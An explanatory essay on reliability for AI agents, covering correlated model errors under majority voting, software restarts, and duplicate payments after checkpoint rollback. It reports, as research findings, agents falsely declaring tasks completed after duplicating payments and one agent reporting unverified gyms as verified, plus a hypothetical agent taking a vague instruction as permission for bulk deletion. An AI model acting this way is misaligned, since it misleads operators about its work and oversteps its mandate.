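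The study left out the largest frontier models, so it does not show how they behave. Each of its problems has a precise specification with one correct behaviour, which Nogueira and colleagues regard as the best case for independent errors. If requirements were ambiguous, versions could also share errors by misreading them in the same way.

### Models often choose the same wrong answer

Agents vote on many things besides code. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to see whether two models make the same mistake. One set had 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, with more options per question, the rate was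 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, more often gave the same wrong answers. Two accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers than two weak ones, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for the company and other shared features. The results on code, where stronger models had more distinctive failures, don't necessarily contradict this, because the two studies measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues tested whether programs fail on the same tests more often than chance predicts, and their weaker models shared simple blunders that the stronger ones avoided. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. For two accurate models, these are mostly questions with a very tempting wrong option, and probably a few with a faulty answer key. It is therefore unsafe to assume that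 better models will make voting either more or less useful in general.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested a majority vote of 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The vote was right on 84.3% of them. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%, and three others also beat the vote. On questions that models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

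The 15 models averaged only about 75%, so the majority vote was much better than a model picked at random. Manrique and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that majority voting does not help. Voting would be a reasonable choice for someone who had no idea which model was best, but a short trial on questions with known answers would usually identify the best model and cost less than running all 15 indefinitely.

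They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this to mean that the group "knows" the answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because at least one of fifteen people guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time. And even if one model's correct answer is more than a lucky guess, a voter cannot tell which model that is.

### A million steps without an error

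*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result in favour of voting. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell sharply beyond that because a single mistake ruins the whole run.

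The system, called MAKER, uses a separate model call for each move of the puzzle. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy that works for any even number of disks, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the system passes to the next call. No prompt contains a long history in which earlier confusion could accumulate.

For each move, the system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the correct answer wins with probability

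pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Suppose the model gets 999 moves in 1,000 right. With one vote per move, the chance of a million correct moves is effectively zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only slightly more voting.

MAKER also discards suspicious answers before they count as votes. Meyerson and colleagues noticed that replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones, and that badly formatted replies often came with muddled reasoning. Discarding both kinds changed the average error rate very little, but it mattered because these replies caused the first two votes to both be wrong on far more moves than if errors were independent.

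GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model, completed the whole sequence without an error when an answer needed a lead of three votes to be accepted. One move took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason.

All of these votes came from one model, the arrangement that gained least in the code study, but the mistakes were of a different kind. The prompt had already explained how to choose each move, so the model's errors were mostly slips that disappeared when it tried again. In a preliminary check on 10,000 moves, two runs had no error in common. Such slips resemble transient faults, whereas a program that omits the 180-degree case has something closer to a deterministic one. Nearly all moves in the puzzle were equally easy, so the variance that undermines voting in the earlier arithmetic was close to zero.

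A few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, but the puzzle is still a fair test of whether a model can carry out a long procedure, which is how they use it. If a program can check a proposed step, checking is better than voting, because one correct proposal is enough, even among several wrong ones. Voting is most useful for small steps that a model usually gets right and that no available program can verify, such as copying the right amount from each of a million differently worded invoices.

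### Does this carry over to open-ended decisions?

An agent that manages a hospital's supplies or answers a customer's complaint rarely has a million small steps laid out in advance, so a person or a model has to decide what the steps are. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish this "insight" from execution and leave it to future work, apart from promising early trials on multiplying large numbers. Voting on every step helps the system carry out a plan reliably, but it does not correct a plan that is wrong from the start.

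Voting also requires that the correct answer be more likely than any wrong one. Suppose a model misreads an instruction 60% of the time, always in the same way. If an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the correct reading wins in 23% of cases, and raising the required lead to ten reduces that to under 2%. More votes make the outcome more consistent, so an operator who sees ten agents agree may treat the result as certain even when it is wrong. If one agent takes "clean up old records" as permission for bulk deletion, other agents that read the same sentence could easily vote the same way.

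Votes also become difficult to count, because two sound treatment plans or contract drafts will almost never match exactly, whereas two agents can propose the same puzzle move in identical words. Matches become rarer as agents do more work between votes. In Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, a model that is 99% accurate per step costs about 23,000 times as much to run with a vote every 1,000 steps as with a vote after every step, because matching sequences almost never occur.

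A designer can use another model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, or which is better, but the judge's mistakes can then affect the result. Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it shared the error. Some judges overrated models from their own company even more.

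Free-form answers may also be worse even before the vote. In Manrique and colleagues' legal test, no model scored above 0.451 on a 0-to-1 scale of factual agreement with an expert's written answer, and only about half of the legal norms the models cited were correct. The score is not a probability of being right, so it can't be used directly in the voting formula, but it suggests that the condition Meyerson and colleagues rely on often fails when models aren't given options to choose from.

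None of these experiments had agents vote on consequential actions during a long, open-ended task. The case against relying on votes in such tasks is an inference from multiple-choice questions, contest problems and one puzzle. A sensible design would separate out any parts of the job that consist of small, well-defined steps and use voting for those, but would not treat unanimous agreement on the plan as evidence that the plan is good.

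### What a mixed panel buys and costs

A model's provider is a poor guide to choosing models for a panel. Manrique and colleagues found that models clustered by ability more than by provider, and that Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Google's Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the code study, effectiveness ranged from below zero for one pair of weak models to 0.69 for the least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A panel chosen by measured correlation can therefore do much better than the 0.44 average.

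The direct way to check whether models fail together is to record which ones fail on the same tasks. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) describes an indirect method for cases where suitable test questions are scarce. Two models' replies to the same open-ended prompts are compressed together, and if this saves a lot of space, the replies share many patterns. The method corrects for how often each character occurs, so the result reflects the order of the text. Among 38 models, the pairs that differed most by this measure had about half as much correlated failure on ten benchmarks as the pairs that differed least (0.086 against 0.167, where 0 is the chance level). Differences in the meaning of the replies, measured in the usual way, showed no such trend. The association is modest after accounting for ability, and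 even the most different pairs stayed above chance, so the method is better for ruling out near-duplicates than for confirming that models fail independently.

The drawbacks are more predictable. Five models need about five times the computation of one, the vote has to wait for every model that could still change the result, and any supplier's update may change which errors the models share. Weak models can also make the panel perform worse than its best model would alone. Nogueira and colleagues advise teams to benchmark the strongest single model before they commit to several, which seems right whenever the panel is meant to produce better answers.

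A second model may be more useful for detecting errors than for voting. Knight and Leveson describe two early systems that used N-version programming with only two versions and compared their outputs, much as a self-checking pair does. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different processors controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if the two versions' outputs disagreed.

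Disagreement between models can serve as a warning even when their errors are substantially correlated. Kim and colleagues found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time, so they still contradict each other in the other 40% of cases. They always disagree when only one is wrong. A designer can have the agent act only when both models agree and otherwise pass the decision to a person or to a simpler, different kind of backup. Agreement is still weak evidence that the models are right, and two working agents that differ only in style will raise false alarms. This arrangement therefore suits decisions with few possible actions, where waiting is safe.

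## Which software faults does a restart cure?

Restarting a program sometimes clears a failure caused by a bug, even though the bug remains in the code. Adding copies of the program doesn't help if they all share the bug. Whether a restart works depends on what triggered the failure and on what the program loads when it starts again.

### Ways to restart

The simplest automatic trigger is a *watchdog timer*, a counter that runs down towards zero. A working program keeps resetting the counter to its full value. If the program hangs, the counter reaches zero and the watchdog restarts the machine. A watchdog is simple to implement because it needs no information about the program's task, but, like a Kubernetes liveness probe, it cannot detect wrong answers.

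A full reboot restarts everything on the machine. According to Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues in *Microreboot*, operators like it because it does not depend on the broken program working properly and because it returns the software to its start state, which is often the state that engineers have tested best. However, it stops all service and erases anything held only in working memory.

Candea and colleagues tested restarting only the faulty component, which they call a *microreboot*, on an auction website modelled on eBay with 500 simulated users. Restarting the whole server process took 19 seconds, while restarting a single component took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. When they injected three faults, ten minutes apart, an average of 3,917 requests failed per process restart and 78 per microreboot. Fewer requests failed with microreboots because the rest of the site kept running and users stayed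 logged in.

Restarting a component is safe only if it holds no data that must be kept. Candea and colleagues therefore moved all important data from the components to a database and a separate store for user sessions.

Returning a program to a recent checkpoint loses less work than restarting it. But according to *End-User Effects of Microreboots in Three-Tiered Internet Systems*, earlier researchers found that general-purpose checkpointing could rescue relatively few existing applications. A reboot is more likely to work because it discards the corrupted state that may have caused the failure.

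Restarting a program before it fails can prevent crashes caused by *software ageing*, the gradual decline of a program that runs for a long time, for example through leaked memory. Candea and colleagues report that some of the largest American financial companies restarted their servers every day for this reason. The researchers automated such restarts on the auction site. When free memory fell below 35%, the system restarted one component after another until 80% was free, and it recorded which components released the most memory so that it could restart those first next time. In a 30-minute test with deliberate leaks, 1,383 requests failed, compared with 11,915 when the system restarted the whole process.

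### What a faster restart is worth

*Availability* is the share of time for which a system delivers its service:

availability = MTTF ÷ (MTTF + MTTR)

Mean time to failure (MTTF) is how long the system works on average before it fails. Mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time from a failure until service is back, including any time before someone notices the failure.

Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, describes a typical outage on a large transaction system. Operators took a few minutes to realise something was wrong and about five more to save a copy of the system's state for later analysis. The operating system and database then took several minutes to start, and reconnecting a large network of terminals could take an hour. Gray puts the whole outage at 90 minutes and says such systems failed about once every two weeks.

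The table compares two ways of improving that system. In the second row, restarts are ten times faster, but no bugs have been fixed.

| System | MTTF | MTTR | Availability | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Gray describes it | 336 hours | 90 minutes | 99.56% | 39 hours |
| Restarts ten times faster | 336 hours | 9 minutes | 99.96% | 3.9 hours |
| Failures ten times rarer | 3,360 hours | 90 minutes | 99.96% | 3.9 hours |

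Faster restarts therefore gain as much as removing nine-tenths of the failures, which is usually much harder. They also reduce the harm from false alarms. The auction site lost about a fiftieth as many requests from a microreboot as from a process restart. The system could perform 49 needless microreboots for every necessary one and still lose slightly fewer requests than with process restarts and perfect detection.

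Availability is an average over a long period, so it is a more useful measure for an auction site than for a landing spacecraft. A nine-minute outage during a 15-minute descent would destroy the spacecraft, even if its availability over the year were high.

### Why a second attempt may succeed

Gray conjectured that most faults in production software are "soft", meaning that a failed operation will usually succeed if the program restarts and tries again. Reviews, testing and months of use expose most of the deterministic faults, since those recur reliably. The remaining faults tend to need an unusual coincidence, such as a full storage area or a lost signal from a device.

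Suppose two parts of a program add entries to the same list, and a programmer forgot to make one wait for the other. The list becomes corrupted only if both write to it at almost the same instant, which rarely happens. A restart doesn't remove the bug, but the timing will almost certainly be different afterward and the program will work.

This also explains how an identical backup can protect against software faults. Gray studied Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, on which a backup process could take over from a failed one. He guessed that Tandem's four million lines of code contained several thousand bugs, yet by his figures software stopped a given system only about once in 50 years. On Ariane 5 the backup unit did not help, because the same number was too large for both units.

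Gray's reasoning applies to software that has been in use for a long time. In his data, about a third of the 166 system failures that customers reported to Tandem over seven months came from new products with a recurring problem. Spacecraft software is often new too, because engineers write or adapt it for one mission and cannot fully reproduce that mission's conditions on Earth. Restarts therefore probably cure a smaller share of its faults than of those in long-used software.

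Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, sorted faults in the flight software of 18 JPL missions by what engineers can do about them. Deterministic faults, or Bohrbugs, are easy to isolate and remove during testing. Mandelbugs, which appear to behave chaotically, are harder to find, but engineers may not need to correct them if a retry works. Ageing-related faults are a subclass of Mandelbugs. The right response to a failure therefore depends on the type of fault, but an onboard computer usually cannot determine this at the time, so a restart rests partly on an untested assumption that the fault is not deterministic.

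For a language agent, the chance that a restart will help depends on which part failed. Many of the bugs that Shah and colleagues found in the software around language models, such as incompatible packages and wrong settings, are deterministic, so they will return after every restart. The model's own errors often disappear on a second attempt, as they did in the Towers of Hanoi runs, but a consistent misreading of an instruction probably will not.

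### When the cause survives the restart

NASA's rover Spirit stopped communicating normally on 21 January 2004, 17 days after it landed on Mars. Reeves and Neilson, in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, traced the problem to the way its software kept track of files in flash memory, which retains its contents without power. Each time the computer started, the software built an index of these files in working memory. The index included entries for deleted files, so deleting files did not make it smaller. One wrong setting let the index take all the free memory, and another caused a task that requested memory when none was left to freeze instead of receiving an error.

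A health monitor, which worked much like a watchdog, found the frozen task and reset the computer. The computer then rebuilt the index from the same files and ran out of memory again. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory*, the computer rebooted more than 130 times. Successive restarts alternated between two copies of the flight software, but this didn't help because both copies read the same files. The frozen task also held a lock that the rover needed to shut down for the night, so the rover's batteries drained until a hardware safeguard disconnected them.

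Spirit's designers had allowed for repeated resets. If an error recurred during start-up, the software waited 15 minutes before each of the first two resets and an hour before the third, then repeated the pattern, to give people on Earth time to intervene. During one of the hour-long waits, engineers received a full session of data showing that the rover had been resetting. They then used a command that made the software ignore the flash memory and start with an empty file system in working memory. The rover lost this instruction whenever its electronics switched off, so the engineers had to resend it each day. They deleted many old files, confirmed that the computer now started normally, and later erased the flash memory completely in case the failed starts had corrupted it. Normal science resumed on the rover's 33rd Martian day, 15 days after the trouble began.

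A similar loop stopped many ordinary computers on 19 July 2024. The security company CrowdStrike sells a program that watches for attacks and runs inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash brings down the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company sent out new detection rules as a data file. The definition for this type of rule had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare them with. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the program had never looked for the missing value. When one of the new rules required a specific value there, the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

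When a machine restarted, it loaded the same file and crashed again. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems entered reboot loops. CrowdStrike's driver loads early in start-up to catch malware that launches before ordinary programs, which left little opportunity to correct the fault automatically. Many machines needed hands-on repair. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says that just over 97% of its installations were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, which is within normal week-to-week variation. A reboot takes minutes, but repairs took several days for some customers because rebooting did not fix the fault.

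CrowdStrike's fixes were mostly meant to stop a bad file from reaching customers or crashing the program. The program now checks that a value exists before reading it, and CrowdStrike sends new rules to a small group of machines first. Spirit's recovery suggests a further safeguard, starting without the most recently changed data. A computer could count its failed starts and, after the third, leave out any file that had arrived since the last successful start. This would be risky for a security product, because an attacker might crash a machine to remove its newest protections. It could suit less exposed software, perhaps including an insulin-pump app that kept restarting.

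### Beresheet's restart during descent

The Israeli lander Beresheet crashed on the Moon on 11 April 2019, after its controllers restarted a sensor that the spacecraft did not need. SpaceIL and Israel Aerospace Industries, which built the lander, never published their full investigation. The most detailed account comes from Israel's Davidson Institute, a science-education organisation that interviewed the heads of the project.

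Beresheet carried two units that measured acceleration, and it could fly with only one. During the descent, one unit shut down. The controllers had to decide quickly, and they chose to restart it rather than continue with the other. In the control-room video, some people can be heard objecting. The restart briefly blocked the computer's connection to the healthy unit. For less than a second, the computer received no acceleration data. It was programmed to treat this as a navigation failure, so it rebooted.

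The reboot took less than two seconds, but it erased the software patches that engineers had used to correct several problems during the flight. The lander could hold these patches only in working memory, and its computer rebooted about five times before they loaded again. Meanwhile the main engine had shut down. It needed voltage from two sources to start, and after the reboots only one worked, because of a defect that the team had discovered just before launch and had no time to repair. Beresheet hit the surface at more than 3,000 kilometres per hour.

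Early reports differ on whether the engine restarted. The Times of Israel's *5-6 attempts to restart Israeli moon lander’s engine failed, investigation finds* (2019) says that engineers did get it running again, but too late to slow the craft enough. The accounts agree that the command to the sensor set off the chain of events that led to the crash. In Davis (2019), *Software Command to Fix Faulty Sensor Doomed Beresheet*, the SpaceIL engineer Yoav Landsman says that the sensor failure alone would not have caused the crash. The second unit could still have failed later in the descent, and the controllers were weighing that risk against the risk of a restart. They appear to have underestimated the risk of a restart because they did not foresee how it would affect the healthy unit.

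### What to check before restarting

Before launch or release, engineers can list everything a program reads as it starts and identify which items could make it fail again. They can also limit how often it restarts. On Candea and colleagues' auction site, the recovery software first restarted single components, then larger parts of the application, then the server process and finally the operating system. It called a person if none of this worked or if the same pattern of failures kept recurring. A language agent that reads a file of its own notes at the start of each run needs the same precautions, because restarting it won't remove a false conclusion from the notes.

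The system must also be able to do without the program while it restarts, and this pause can last longer than the program takes to load. Beresheet's computer was back within two seconds, but the lander also needed its patches reloaded and its engine running again. Orion can reset a flight computer module during flight because other modules keep control while it restarts. A restart that is routine on the launch pad can be too dangerous an hour later, so the rule that triggers it should account for the mission phase.

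Finally, a restarted program may have outdated information about the world. After an unexpected reset, Spirit's software did not have the correct pointing direction for its main antenna. The antenna had not moved, but the rover could not aim it until people on Earth commanded a calibration, and the next scheduled transmission failed. Orion's modules can get such information from each other, but a lone computer has to measure it again or wait for someone to supply it.

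A restart may also leave behind wrong data that the program has already written elsewhere. Candea and colleagues injected 26 kinds of fault into the auction site. Restarting components restored service after most of them, but where a fault had written plausible wrong values, such as two users' swapped identities, somebody often had to correct the database by hand. Restarting the whole process would not have avoided this. Their simpler fault detector, which looked for error messages and obviously impossible pages, could not detect a quietly altered bid, which was revealed only by comparing the site with a healthy copy.

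A related problem arises when a program restarts after sending a request but before receiving the reply, because it cannot determine whether the request took effect. Repeating a search is harmless, but repeating a payment may charge the customer twice. Candea and colleagues therefore automatically retried only requests that are safe to repeat, and they suggest rollback or compensating actions, such as a refund, for the rest. A language agent that restarts halfway through a task may have left several such requests unresolved, and restoring its memory to an earlier state would also erase its record of making them.

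## Can an AI agent be returned to a safe earlier state?

When a language agent crashes halfway through a task, its operators can often return it to a checkpoint, but this reverses only some of the agent's changes. Everything a rollback restores is inside the *recovery boundary*. Anything outside it stays as it is, including any payment the agent has made since the checkpoint. The checkpoint may also already contain the mistake that led to the crash.

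### What each kind of recovery restores

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent has read and concluded, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from its changes to the outside world, which are only partly reversible. A finer division helps when planning a recovery:

| Part of the state | Restart | Rollback to a checkpoint | Replacing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | reloads the same ones | keeps the same ones | changes them |
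| Context (the text the model reads at each step) | clears it, unless the system saved it | usually restores it | passes it on to the new model |
| Long-term memory | keeps it | restores it only if the checkpoint includes it | keeps it |
| Workspace files | keeps them, unless storage is temporary | restores them only if the checkpoint includes them | keeps them |
| Running programs | stops them | restores them only from a copy of the whole machine | leaves them running |
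| Outside services | no effect | no effect | no effect |

Replacing an agent's model fixes only faults in the model itself, because the new model takes over the old one's notes, files and half-finished tasks. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that corrupted long-term memory can outlast the session that produced it and mislead the agent much later. They classified 435 works on this kind of persistent state and found more research on storing and retrieving it than on recovering it.

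Existing products differ in what they save and restore. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares five of them. LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents, save the agent's messages, results and pending steps, but not the files it works on. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, and Cline, a coding agent, save project files. A rollback in Hermes also undoes the latest turn of the conversation, but no earlier ones, while Cline lets its user restore the files, the task history or both. E2B, a service that runs agents in isolated cloud machines, copies a machine's files and working memory together, including any running programs. None of the five can restore an outside service.

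### Paying one invoice twice

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice for €500. A manager approves the payment, and the system saves a checkpoint in which the invoice is approved but unpaid. The agent sends the payment and the bank carries it out, but the agent crashes before the system saves another checkpoint. The system restores the last checkpoint as designed, and because the invoice is unpaid in that checkpoint, the agent pays it again.

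Payment services commonly prevent duplicate payments by having the paying program attach a unique reference, called an *idempotency key*, to each request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result and moves no money. A conventional program can keep the key the same, for example by saving it before sending the request. But after a restore, a language agent writes the request again and may generate a different key, so the service treats it as a new payment.

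Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with a coding agent and a simulated bank that checked for repeated references. All 10 runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 runs without one did. The checkpoint came just before the payment, the worst possible place, so the experiment shows that a restore can cause duplicate payments but not how often this happens in practice. The problem does appear to occur in practice, as Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated actions or similar trouble in every one.

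Switching off the model's random sampling does not reliably make its output identical between runs, because rounding can still differ. Comparing the content of requests can also miss duplicates. "Invoice 4471, March" and "March services (inv. 4471)" describe the same payment, but a program that compares them character by character would treat them as two. Some services reject a request that reuses an old key with different details, which prevents the second charge but leaves the agent with an error to interpret.

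Another option is to record the payment before sending it. If the agent crashes between the two steps, the restored agent finds a record of a payment that was never sent, and so never sends it. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows that sent payments or messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the record. Acting first led to a repeated or skipped action in 90 of them, and recording first did so in 93. These are not everyday failure rates, because the researchers timed every interruption to hit the vulnerable moment. If a crash hit that moment once in 10,000 payments, a company that made 100,000 payments a year would have about ten wrong ones.

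### Checking before trying again

An agent that is unsure whether a payment went through can check the bank statement before trying again. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how well this kind of check works for agents, using six simulated services and 25,930 test episodes. The agents received a timeout or another fault and had to work out what had happened, but they did not crash themselves.

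Checking before retrying worked very well when the payment had gone through and only the reply was lost. The strongest models, which Li had told to perform each action exactly once, duplicated the payment in 0.5% of episodes, compared with 18% for weaker models. But when the first request was still on its way, the strongest models duplicated the payment in 56% of episodes, because they checked before the request arrived, found no payment, and sent another request.

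Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this. Whether the network has lost a request or only delayed it, the agent gets no reply and finds no payment on the statement. To finish the job when a request is lost, the agent must eventually send it again. It will therefore also resend a request that is delayed long enough, and the original will arrive as well. Waiting for the longest possible delay before checking would help, but few services state what that is.

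Idempotency keys solve this problem because the late request and the repeat carry the same key, so the service acts on only one of them. When Li made keys available for every operation that changes something, the agents used them in 98% of episodes, and the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In every episode that still had duplicates, the agent had either sent its first request without a key or changed the key when it retried.

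This seems to conflict with the 10 duplicates out of 10 that Zheng and colleagues found. The results probably differ because Li's agents still had their earlier messages in context and could copy the key from them, whereas a rollback removes those messages. It is therefore safer for ordinary code to create the key from something stable, such as the invoice number, and store it outside the recovery boundary. When Li tried a similar arrangement, in which software around the model attached the keys, agents performed every action exactly once in 99% of episodes.

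Operators should not expect the agent to report a duplicate. In 90% of the episodes in which an agent duplicated something, it reported the task as completed.

### Keeping a log of outside effects

Many services, such as email, don't accept keys. For these, Zheng and colleagues propose an *effect log*, a record of every irreversible action, which the system keeps outside the agent's own state. Their design, ACRFence, would sit between the agent and its tools. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log, ignoring details that normally vary, such as reference numbers and times.

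If the new request meant the same as a logged one, ACRFence would return the recorded reply without repeating the action. If it differed in substance, such as by naming a different recipient, ACRFence would block it until the agent or its operator explicitly started a new branch of the task. It would also warn an agent that was about to reuse a one-time approval.

Zheng and colleagues have not yet built ACRFence, so there are no test results for it. They acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request. Two genuine €500 instalments to the same supplier look much like one payment and its accidental repeat. The log can also miss a payment if the logging program crashes after the bank pays but before recording the payment. *Agent libOS* (2026) reviews systems that do give guarantees about outside effects and finds that they need something besides a local log, such as a service that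 recognises repeats or a completion record that the service saves together with the change itself.

An effect log is still useful without such help. If the system writes an entry before and after each action, a payment with only the first entry may or may not have gone through, and someone can ask the bank about it.

### Five ways a restored agent can be wrong

Wu and colleagues also looked for problems other than repeated payments. They ran 347 tasks from two collections of agent tests, mostly command-line and database work, under each of the five products, for a total of 1,735 executions. In each execution, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and looked for five types of failure. An execution could show more than one type.

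| What goes wrong | Example | Executions |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | The agent remembers approving a file, but the system has since rebuilt the file from an old template | 1,166 (67.2%) |
| Restored parts come from different moments | The conversation dates from after a successful test, but the code dates from before the repair | 489 (28.2%) |
| The outside world has changed | A saved mailing list includes someone who has left the company | 198 (11.4%) |
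| The agent takes a different path the second time | A random selection of tests misses a defect that the first selection found | 1,174 (67.7%) |
| An outside effect remains, but the agent's record of it is gone | The agent requests a second access key and forgets the first, which stays active | 40 (2.3%) |

The last type, which includes the repeated invoice, was rare mainly because few of the tasks involved outside services. An agent that handles payments all day would have far more opportunities for it.

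The first two types depend heavily on where the recovery boundary lies. LangGraph and CrewAI, which don't save files, left out something important in 628 of their 694 executions. Hermes and Cline do save files, but restored them out of step with the conversation in 489 of 694. E2B had neither problem in any of its 347 executions, because it copies the whole machine at one instant. It makes these copies only on request, and Wu and colleagues requested one after every tool call. Adding files to a checkpoint therefore helps only if the system saves and restores them together with the conversation.

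The two-thirds figure measures how often repeated work took a different path, not how often tasks ended badly. A different path can be as good as the first, or better. Wu and colleagues repeated the work three times and looked for differences in important states, meaning those that could affect the outcome of the task if changed. All the executions used one model, DeepSeek-v4. Language models did the initial search for failures, and the researchers then inspected every case by hand and found the search 99.5% accurate.

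One cause is easy to remove. The saved text often contained expressions such as "now" or "current state", which refer to something else after a restore. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 of these. Replacing "now" with a specific time, such as "14:05 on 3 March", keeps the meaning the same after a restore.

### When the earlier state was already faulty

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines how often correctly restoring an earlier state would have rescued a failed task. It traces each of 95 failed runs to the earliest mistake that led to the failure. Nearly all the runs came from two systems in which several agents work together to answer questions.

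In 35 of the 95 runs, restoring the agent's own state to just before that mistake would have been enough. In 56, the mistake was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the error had spread to shared state, which the restore would not have changed.

Finding the right checkpoint would also have been difficult. In the two main systems, the mistake typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the wrong result appeared after a further 67%. In a 100-step run, the mistake would occur at about step 18 and become visible at about step 85. The most recent checkpoint would almost always contain it. The figure of 35 therefore holds only if somebody already knows where the fault began. Wang and colleagues judged that checkpoints would have both noticed the fault and reached the faulty state in only one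 run.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the mistake before the failure, such as a tool result or a message from another agent. In 60 of those 68, no agent acted on it. One agent whose job was to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but the response did not fully remove the faulty state in any of the 95. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form. An independent checker that reads the ignored evidence might do better.

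These numbers are uncertain, partly because a language model, Claude, did all the annotation. One instance read each run, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how far human annotators would agree with it. Human labels of the decisive mistake already existed for 88 of the runs, and Claude's choice was within one step of them in 59% of those runs. Perfect agreement was unlikely because the two labels are defined slightly differently. The sample was not random, and it came from collections published in 2025, so newer agents may behave differently. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study provides almost no evidence about repeated payments.

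The 56 is also a judgement about what would have happened, since nobody restored these agents and ran them again. It may be too pessimistic, because Wu and colleagues found that a restored agent often takes a different path. Some faulty plans may therefore behave like transient faults, though a garbled task description probably would not.

### Rewinding with a note about what failed

A rollback erases both the effects of a failed attempt and the agent's memory of it, so the agent may fail the same way again. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed *AgentRewind* to prevent this. It saves the conversation and the workspace files together before each decision. When the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note on what it tried and learned. The system restores the conversation and files from that checkpoint, then adds the note to the conversation.

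In one test, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue image files, six of which were deliberately broken and had to stay that way. A wrong setting in the cataloguing tool overwrote those six with valid images. An agent that could only continue after the error made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning recovered the originals but lost its finished repairs, and none of its 26 attempts met every requirement. An agent using AgentRewind went back to just before the cataloguing step, kept its repairs, read its own note about the setting and finished the task.

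Zhuang and colleagues tested the method on 82 engineering tasks with the model GPT-5.4. They also removed one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Conversation goes back, files stay as they are | 43.9% |
| Files go back, conversation stays as it is | 65.9% |
| Both go back, but without a note | 51.2% |

Two of the incomplete versions did worse than no rewinding. An agent that forgets its recent work while its files still contain that work has the mismatch that Wu and colleagues describe. An agent without a note cannot tell whether its next idea has already failed. Wang and colleagues could only infer that a restored agent often repeats its mistake, and this result gives that view some experimental support.

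The advantage was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing collection of command-line tasks, where AgentRewind raised the completion rate from 78.7% to 83.1%. Zhuang and colleagues also tested AgentRewind on 50 runs that had already got stuck. It rescued 15, compared with 4 when the agent simply continued.

Results on the 82 tasks probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. The same researchers developed the method and assembled the tasks, many of which involve steps that ordinary tools cannot undo. After every submission, an automatic test also showed the agent the first requirement it had failed. Outside a benchmark there is often no such test, and without one, agents may not realise they should rewind, judging by the evidence they ignored in the 95 failed runs.

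AgentRewind restores only workspace files. It reads the results of outside actions taken before the checkpoint from its log, so it does not repeat them, but it cannot undo outside actions taken after the checkpoint. If the agent chooses to rewind, it could first write a note saying "I have already paid this invoice" to prevent a second payment. The agent has no chance to write a note before a sudden crash, so one that handles money also needs an effect log or stable keys.

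### Undoing what a rollback cannot reach

If a rollback cannot reverse an outside action, a *compensating action* such as a refund can sometimes offset it. Database researchers introduced the *saga* in 1987 as a long job split into steps, each with its own compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

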